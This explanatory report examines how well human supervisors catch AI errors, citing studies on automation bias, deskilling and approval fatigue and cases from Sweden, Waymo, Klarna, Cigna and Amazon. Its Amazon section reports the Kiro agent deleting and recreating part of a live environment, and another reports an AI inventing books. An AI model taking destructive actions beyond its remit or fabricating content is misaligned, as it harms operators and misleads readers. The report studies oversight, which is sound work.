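People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same effect in people who label images to train AI. Students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. When only 10% of the pictures showed blast cells, the students missed 51.1% of the blast cells, although the researchers had told them the 10% figure.

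Adding more checkers didn't help. In a study by Epping and colleagues, the majority verdict of seven students missed slightly more blast cells than a single student did. If each person has a 48.9% chance of spotting a blast cell, a majority of three has only a 48.4% chance, even if they judge independently. The insurer would do better to hold back a letter whenever either of two supervisors objects. At the same 48.9% rate, two supervisors who missed errors independently would together catch about 74% of them, but they would also hold back more good letters.

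This makes improvements in the AI less useful than they seem. Suppose the supervisor misses 20% of errors when 10% of letters are wrong, so that 2% of letters go out wrong. The supplier then reduces the AI's error rate to 2%. If she still missed 20% of errors, only 0.4% of letters would go out wrong. If she misses half because errors are now rare, 1% go out wrong. The AI makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that reach customers has only halved. Cell pictures are very different from insurance letters, so the 51% is not a reliable estimate for a claims office.

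### Automation bias

Boredom and the rarity of errors would also affect someone checking letters written by people, but automation bias arises because the work came from a machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students who had only the gauges responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Others also had a computer that was supposed to alert them to these events. When it failed to do so, they responded only 59% of the time, although the gauges still showed the event. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, they usually followed it.

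Experts can also miss AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
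|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice. The group offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group offered flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

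These experiments gave people more wrong advice than a good AI product would, so they show what happens when the AI is wrong, but not whether people do better or worse with it overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

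When participants had the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the AI's sources supported it. If they thought at least one source supported the AI, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%). The researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random, and harder questions may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer could miss the error in the burst-pipe customer's refusal letter, because the letter cites a genuine clause.

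Automation bias also weakens the plan to have the supervisor read only the letters the AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions for which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people considerably on the questions it had got right but made no meaningful difference on the ones it had got wrong. On those, people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

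The insurer could hide the draft in uncertain cases and let her decide from the file. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) finds that withholding uncertain output does more good than harm, but also that people miss more problems when it is withheld. They may take the missing output as a sign that nothing is wrong. Deciding from the file would also take her far longer than reading a draft.

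### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the best-known problem with supervising machines. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to deal with whatever goes wrong. But dealing with it takes skills that come from running the plant, which the person no longer does. Bainbridge warned that a skilled operator whose job has become watching the machines "may now be an inexperienced one", a passage Friedrichsen quotes in *AI and the ironies of automation*. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would never acquire.

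Two recent studies support her. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started to use AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the drop.

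In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor needs most.

Knowledge of the work also mattered in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An insurer should therefore choose its supervisor for her knowledge of claims and try to help her keep it. If the AI gets 2% of 400 letters a week wrong, a handler who used to write 40 now writes eight at most. She could keep in practice by deciding another four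 claims a week without seeing the AI's draft, but at an hour each they would take a tenth of her time.

### How software developers supervise agents

Software developers have more experience supervising AI than most people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

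The developers did much of their supervising before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, but they reviewed the result afterwards. One of them read and approved every line because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what the code did.

Most developers found ways to read less code. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof the code was correct, or skimmed the code along with the agent's own summary of its changes. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said.

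Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as a necessary response to having too much to read, which seems fair. Interviews can't show how many errors reviewers miss as a result. But participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment who relied on passing tests would have missed every silent error, because the researchers designed those errors to pass the tests.

The developers also complained that whenever an agent corrected something, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else. The claims supervisor has the same problem. If she asks the AI to fix a letter instead of rewriting it herself, she saves up to an hour but must check it for another 10 minutes.

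### Agents that push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame weak human oversight mostly on the design of the agents. An agent produces plans, explanations and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission to continue so often that the user starts approving without looking ("approval fatigue"). Relying on the agent erodes the knowledge the user needs to judge its work, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that because developers use human feedback to train models, careless approvals could teach the next model that bad work is acceptable.

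They want developers to build in pauses at important decisions and to help users understand what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills.

The argument draws on real findings, but it comes from a position paper with no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence about agents comes from the interviews with developers, which Passi also helped to analyse, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Those developers stayed involved by putting effort into the plan. A claims supervisor could do something similar by writing the rules for burst-pipe refusals before the AI applies them.

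### More output for each person

In the experiments with programmers and doctors, each person dealt with one AI system and a handful of tasks, so the results don't show how error detection changes when one person supervises five agents or reads 2,400 letters instead of 400. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of agents that work together, but this warning doesn't measure the effect on detection.

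The best available evidence comes from radiology without AI. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. At the higher miss rate, a radiologist who reads twice as many scans in a day would make more than five times as many major misses. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had only five radiologists, but it suggests that uncaught errors can grow much faster than output.

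Supervising AI may also take more mental effort per item than doing the work without it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers showed a higher workload when an AI assistant helped them understand code than when they read it alone. They still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare the AI's account with their own understanding. The extra load was similar for short and long programs and across levels of experience.

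Employers still depend heavily on human checks. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. In 68%, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such frequent intervention keeps each check manageable but limits how many agents one person can run.

### Whether accountability makes people more careful

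A supervisor may check harder if she has to answer for every mistake. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with a flight simulator. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who did not. They were less likely to miss events that the computer did not report or to follow its wrong instructions.

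The results with professionals were less encouraging. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Professionals may already feel responsible for their work, so a manager's warning may add little.

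In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided, to someone whose opinion they can't guess. People who answer only for the outcome, or who have already committed to a decision, often put their effort into defending what they decided. An insurer would therefore do better to pick a few signed letters each week and ask its supervisor what she checked than to reprimand her after each complaint.

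These experiments are decades old, and their computers gave short warnings and instructions, not persuasive letters. In a more recent interview, quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a developer who found that AI had made the work harder said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it." Other people seem to adjust their checking to the stakes. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks had felt unimportant and they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how careful people are at work.

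Careful checking takes time, though. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. If accountability works mainly by making people take longer, it can't help a supervisor much when the employer sets the pace.

Being accountable might still make her search more efficiently. In Lijo's model of checking, *k* is the average time she needs to find an error. Suppose being accountable reduces *k* from 5 minutes to 4.

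| Minutes per letter | Errors caught at *k* = 5 | Errors caught at *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 22% |
| 6 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% |

Even with this fairly generous effect, she misses almost four-fifths of the errors when she has one minute per letter. She would catch far more with six minutes per letter and no threat of punishment.

Friedrichsen goes further, saying that punishing people for errors they miss while monitoring punishes them for being human and will only make them burn out or resign. That is too sweeping, given the experiment from 2000, but it is about right for a supervisor who has one minute per letter.

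### What helps people catch more errors

Reviewers can do much better than 39%. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which 63.6% of notes made by speech recognition contained a clinically significant error before human review, and 7.8% did afterward. In that study, a professional transcriptionist corrected each note before the doctor, who had been in the room, checked and signed it, whereas the claims supervisor works alone and never met the customer.

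Doctors also did well in a small study of an AI that drafts discharge notes for emergency patients. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The drafts had six omissions, but the doctors left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote the same notes by hand.

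People at work don't always copy what the AI gives them, either. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, some doctors received an AI's report before the consultation. A computer program did barely better than chance at telling their notes from those of other doctors. This suggests that the doctors made up their own minds, although the trial didn't test what they would have done with a wrong report.

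Feedback helped the programmers fix more silent errors. After their first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent, and they were better at recognising a fault when they saw one. Practice may account for some of the improvement. The claims supervisor would get this kind of feedback only if someone found her mistakes and told her about them.

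The insurer could provide it by planting letters with known errors, which would also make errors more common. Epping and colleagues tried something similar with 290 people on a website where users compete to label medical images. One-fifth of the ordinary images showed blast cells, and the site mixed in feedback images, for which it told users the right answer. When half of the feedback images showed blast cells, instead of a fifth, users missed fewer blast cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

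Asking users for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When one-fifth of the feedback images showed blast cells, the combined yes-or-no verdicts of nine people missed 28% of the blast cells. Combining nine probabilities and correcting for people's tendency to guess too low cut the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of normal cells. But this takes nine people per image, which would defeat the insurer's purpose.

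Planting errors also takes up the supervisor's time. If 8 of 400 letters are wrong, the insurer would have to add about 36 letters with planted errors to bring the share of wrong letters she reads up to a tenth. At 6 minutes each, reading the added letters would take more than three and a half hours of her week. In return, the insurer would learn what share of the errors she catches.

The AI's explanations are a less reliable aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Seeing the photograph of the burst pipe next to the clause would probably help the supervisor more than reading the AI's justification for its refusal.

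Errors are easier to catch in software because programmers can run the code. Reid and colleagues point out that errors in code tend to surface quickly, while in law a qualified person has to assess the work. The claims supervisor can have a program check names, dates and sums, but she still has to remember what the program hasn't tested.

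## What happened in workplaces that tried it

Employers rarely publish how many AI errors their supervisors miss. Enough is public to compare six workplaces, but only one, a Swedish breast screening programme, tested its arrangement in a randomised trial. In some of the others, the person who answered for the work hadn't checked it at all.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes a trial in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read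 those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at the images without the marks.

Radiologists, not the AI, decided whether to give each woman the all-clear or call her back for more tests. Two radiologists could meet to settle a difficult case.

The interim results covered about 80,000 women, half in each group. Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345) than in the other (83,231). If a reading took equally long in both groups, one radiologist with AI did the reading of about 1.8 without it. The ratio can't rise much above two, because one radiologist still has to read every mammogram. The final results' lead author, Jessie Gommers, thinks screening still needs that radiologist, AJMC (2026) reports.

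*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results from about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got the all-clear.

A missed cancer goes unnoticed at first, so the researchers had to wait up to two years to see which women developed symptoms or were diagnosed between screenings. There were 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes it unlikely that AI support raised the number by more than 18%.

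In earlier studies of the same software, the tenth of examinations with the highest risk scores contained 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, so the clinic could use its second readings where they were most likely to help. However, that top tenth contained only 45% of the cancers that radiologists had missed.

The Swedish radiologists read the images themselves, and the AI replaced only some of the second readings. The trial therefore doesn't support the arrangement Doctorow imagines, in which a few radiologists sign diagnoses that an AI has made. The hypothetical insurer couldn't save time in the same way, because only one handler decided each claim. The radiologists were also unusually well practised. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

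The radiologists remained responsible for their decisions. A Swedish patient harmed by an avoidable missed diagnosis can claim compensation from the care provider's insurance without proving that a particular doctor was negligent. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening.

### Remote assistants for robotaxis

A driverless taxi can signal some of its own problems, as a loom can. When a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can't interpret a situation, it can send a request for help to a remote assistant. The assistant views the car's camera feeds and might suggest a lane, but the software still controls the car and can weigh the suggestion against other information.

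Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Some of those cars are parked or charging, so each assistant replaces fewer than 43 drivers. The company also says that its cars drive more than four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If a human taxi driver covered 15 miles an hour, one assistant would replace about 23 drivers. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and recover the cars, so the total saving in labour is smaller.

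Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, 20 cars would keep an assistant busy for 60% of a shift. The spare time was useful because a car stopped in traffic can't wait long while the assistant helps another one.

It is harder to judge how busy assistants are today. Senator Ed Markey's office (2026) asked seven American companies how often humans intervened, among other things. The companies refused to give the number, which Markey called a "stunning lack of transparency" (TechYes, 2026). Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule (Human Progress, 2026). That ratio was partly meant to protect taxi drivers' jobs, so it isn't a good measure of how much help the cars needed.

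The companies also give their remote staff different powers. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) says that some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph.

Robotaxis also make errors without alerting anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. A car whose software wrongly determines that it may pass a bus won't request help, so adding more assistants wouldn't prevent this.

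After a crash, the company usually has to answer for it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, because its software hadn't recognised that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company reached a settlement with the pedestrian. Cruise later paid a $500,000 fine after admitting it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

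The outcome was very different after the 2018 Uber crash, when prosecutors charged the safety driver. A remote assistant can hardly be at fault if the car never sent a request for help. If an assistant's careless answer leads to a crash, the employer will normally have to pay the victim. The assistant is easier to blame at a company that lets remote staff steer, because someone steering a car has much more control over what it does. Since July 2026, California has let police send a notice of a traffic offence to the company behind a driverless car, which solves the problem of having no driver to ticket.

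Waymo has kept the arrangement and continues to expand. Of the six workplaces, it comes closest to the high ratio of machines to workers that fault signals made possible in weaving.

### Customer service at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, relied largely on customers to notice when its AI made mistakes. Its AI assistant answers customers directly, and no employee approves each reply. In 2024, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024).

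That figure was Klarna's estimate of the labour it had saved, and it hadn't dismissed 700 people. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats. Split among 700 people, that is nearly 3,300 conversations each, or about 20 an hour in a 160-hour month. An agent could manage that only with easy questions or by answering several customers at once. The estimate is plausible if the AI took mostly easy questions, but then it doesn't show that the AI could replace the agents who handled the rest.

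In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring freelance customer service agents. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents* reports that customers would now always be able to speak to a person.

The word "reverses" in that headline is too strong. The AI was still handling about two-thirds of inquiries, and Klarna told Fortune that, apart from hiring the freelancers, it still wasn't replacing employees who left. Sacra reports that by early 2026 Klarna estimated that the AI was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. So Klarna kept the AI and expanded its role, while adding people for customers who wanted or needed them.

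Some AI errors in customer service get noticed because an annoyed customer asks for a human. But a customer who gets a plausible wrong answer about a late fee may simply pay it. When Klarna launched its assistant, it reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, which suggests that many answers solved the problem. The figure doesn't show how many customers believed a wrong answer and never wrote back.

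Klarna has not published how many employees monitor the assistant or take over its difficult conversations, so its substitution ratio is unknown. The company answers for the assistant's mistakes, as Air Canada did for its chatbot's. Klarna's chief executive, who had the power to change the arrangement, also publicly took some of the criticism.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

At the American health insurer Cigna, a doctor did sign each denial. Cigna's PxDx process, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis code on the claim. If the diagnosis is on a list that Cigna accepts for that procedure, the software pays the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, known as medical directors, to be denied.

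ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

If she had spent ten minutes on each of those claims, she would have needed more than 20,000 hours, the work of about 60 full-time doctors over two months. PxDx didn't replace 60 doctors, but it made it profitable for Cigna to refuse low-cost claims. Alan Muney, the former executive who created the system, told ProPublica that paying such claims had previously been cheaper than reviewing them. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying for every nerve test of a certain kind without opening the patient's file. It expected that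 adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denied claim.

Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. It also says that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them. Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no AI or algorithm.

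If the software is as simple as Cigna says, the case is even more relevant to the claim that consistent machines need little supervision. Software that compares codes gives the same result every time, but that result can still be wrong for a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency, which the test was supposed to detect. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

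A doctor who signs a wrongful denial doesn't find out about the mistake unless the patient appeals, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would. If that rate also applied to wrongful denials, 95 of every 100 wrongly denied patients would never alert Cigna to its mistake.

Patients in California sued Cigna rather than the doctors whose names appeared on its denial letters. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because a doctor controlled it. The judge rejected a reading that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Hilton calls the decision a summary judgment,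 but Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) shows that it was a ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss, in which a judge assesses whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let at least some of the plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. He dismissed their direct claims for benefits but allowed them to try again. He also dismissed three plaintiffs' legal claims after Cigna presented evidence that PxDx hadn't denied their insurance claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but again denied that it was an algorithm.

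The case is far from a verdict. Another plaintiff left it on 12 August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Two named patients remain who hope to represent a larger group, but the court hadn't yet decided whether they could. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides proposed that the patients submit their main argument for representing the group by 29 October 2026 and their final reply by 15 March 2027. The existing schedule set a trial for 30 November 2027. By August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, many of which are also relevant to a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

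Even if Cigna eventually wins, the judge's reasoning is a warning to the hypothetical insurer. If it promises in its policies that a qualified person will decide each claim, a supervisor who signs letters without opening the files may not fulfil that promise.

### A summer reading list with invented books

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, only five of which existed. NPR (2025) reported that the other ten were invented books credited to real authors, such as a novel about artificial rain credited to Percival Everett. The same supplement appeared in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

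The list was part of a 64-page section, according to Futurism (2025). Its writer, freelancer Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to research it. He told 404 Media that he usually checked the AI's output but hadn't this time, and that he couldn't believe he had missed such obvious errors (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, 2025).

The errors were hard to notice, since an invented title looks much like a real one, but they were easy to check for. The claims supervisor may have to search a long file for one photograph, whereas Buscaglia could have caught nearly all the errors by looking up the 15 books in a search engine, which takes perhaps 15 minutes. It is fair to give him much of the blame for missing them.

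Several other people could have caught them too. Buscaglia worked for King Features, which sells ready-made articles to newspapers. The *Sun-Times*' circulation department bought the supplement, and the newspaper printed it "without review from our editorial team", it admitted in a statement quoted by Popverse. About a fifth of the newspaper's staff had recently taken buyouts. Apparently nobody between the freelancer and the reader had the job of checking whether the books existed.

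*Fictional fiction* (Bauder, 2025) reports that King Features fired Buscaglia. The company said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that he hadn't disclosed his use of it. If so, King Features had not asked him to supervise an AI in place of other writers. But it sold his work to newspapers without finding errors that a quick search would have revealed, and the newspapers printed it. In Doctorow's terms, Buscaglia, a freelancer, absorbed the blame for King Features and the newspapers too.

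Nobody has published how many writers and editors a supplement of this size used to employ, so we can't tell how many people's work Buscaglia was doing. The arrangement ended with his dismissal. The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its digital edition and promised to change how it handled outside material. An editor would probably have prevented the embarrassment by spending an hour on the supplement, which is very little compared with the harm to the newspaper's reputation.

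### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies usually had a second programmer review code long before AI began to write it. AI has made code quicker to write, so reviewers now have more to read.

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analyzed records from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes into their companies' code, but the time taken to review a change rose by 91%. Review time includes the hours a change waits for someone to look at it, so a growing queue could cause this rise even if reviewers spent no longer reading each change. The heavy users may also have differed from other teams in ways unrelated to AI.

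If a senior engineer reviews the work of five developers who each submit two changes a day, and each change takes her 20 minutes, she spends 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on review. If AI doubles the developers' output, she spends 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly her whole workday. If output rises further, changes will have to wait or she will have to read faster, unless tests or other tools do more of the checking.

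Few studies have directly measured how much time people spend reviewing AI code. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, experienced programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they were allowed to use AI. They were using tools from early 2025 and did much of the work themselves, so the share is probably higher for a programmer who hands a whole task to a newer agent.

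Amazon made peer review mandatory before anyone could get access to its live systems after an outage that involved its AI coding agent, Kiro. According to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro had deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in, causing a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Amazon replied that the incident had affected one service in one region, and blamed a person for giving the agent too much access.

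A dispute about a second rule followed in March 2026. A faulty software update had taken down Amazon's website and shopping app for nearly six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The new rule would require a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such requirement existed. It also said only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI, and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

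The two accounts of the March rule can't both be right, so the mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage is better evidence that Amazon changed its practice. A rule like the one reported would make senior engineers supervise their colleagues' AI output. It would probably catch some errors, but it would also limit how much junior engineers could release, because there would be no more senior engineers to review it than before.

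Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage may also be partly fair. Someone who gives an agent permission to delete a live system has made a mistake, even if the agent initiated the deletion. But the person who set the permissions may have had no way to predict what Kiro would do, and the company decided which safeguards to build around it. Amazon acknowledged that it shouldn't rely on one person to get the permissions right when it added a second reviewer.

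Errors in code tend to surface soon after release, so engineers can often undo a faulty change within hours. Quick review is therefore less risky for a software company that releases changes gradually and can reverse them.

### The six workplaces compared

| Workplace | How much one person covered | Were errors signalled? | Who answered | Did it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | The reading of about 1.8 radiologists | Partly, by a risk score | Radiologists and the care provider | Yes, and it is spreading |
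| Waymo | About 43 cars | Often, when the car asked for help | Mainly the company | Yes |
| Klarna | Not published | Only if the customer noticed | The company | Yes, with more human agents |
| Cigna | Up to 121,000 denials in two months | Only if the patient appealed | The company, in court | Cigna defends it, and the case continues |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement | Unknown share of 64 pages | No | Mainly the freelancer | No |
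| Amazon | Not published | Often only after release | Amazon blamed user error for the Kiro outage | Yes, with more review |

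## How far variability limits the replacement of workers

The argument for a limit on how many workers one supervisor of AI can replace has five steps. Someone must answer for each output, and that person must be able to check it. If the output is inconsistent, she must check every item, and the time this takes doesn't shrink as production gets cheaper. So she can replace only a limited number of workers. Each step faces a serious objection, and several objections get stronger as AI improves.

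### A guarantee instead of a name

The hypothetical insurer could promise to put right any wrong letter and set money aside for it, without asking anyone to sign, and this might well be cheaper. A supervisor who earns £30 an hour costs £1,200 a week. If the AI gets 2% of 400 letters a week wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she prevents 6.4 wrong letters a week. She saves the insurer money only if an uncaught error costs it more than about £190 on average.

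A guarantee pays only the customers who know that something went wrong. If one wronged customer in four complains, the insurer pays for a quarter of its errors, and the supervisor is worth her wages to the insurer only if the average error does at least £750 of harm. A customer who believes the mistaken letter about her burst pipe gets nothing from the fund. To treat her fairly, the insurer would have to look for its own errors by checking at least a sample of the AI's work.

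Anyone who sells a guarantee also has to know the error rate to price it, and Catalini and colleagues treat checking as part of how firms that insure AI work would make money. So a guarantee can replace the signature on each letter, at least where money can repair the harm and no law requires a personal signature. The company is still responsible for the letters, and it still needs some people who can tell whether a letter is correct.

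### Errors that a firm can afford

Firms already skip checking AI output where mistakes do little harm. In Indian call centres, AI voice agents now handle password resets and questions about orders. If the AI misunderstands a request for a new password, the caller still can't log in and tries again, so nobody needs to listen to every call. Ravindran and colleagues compared industry price guides and estimated that a human agent costs roughly 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally managed AI agent 4 to 9.

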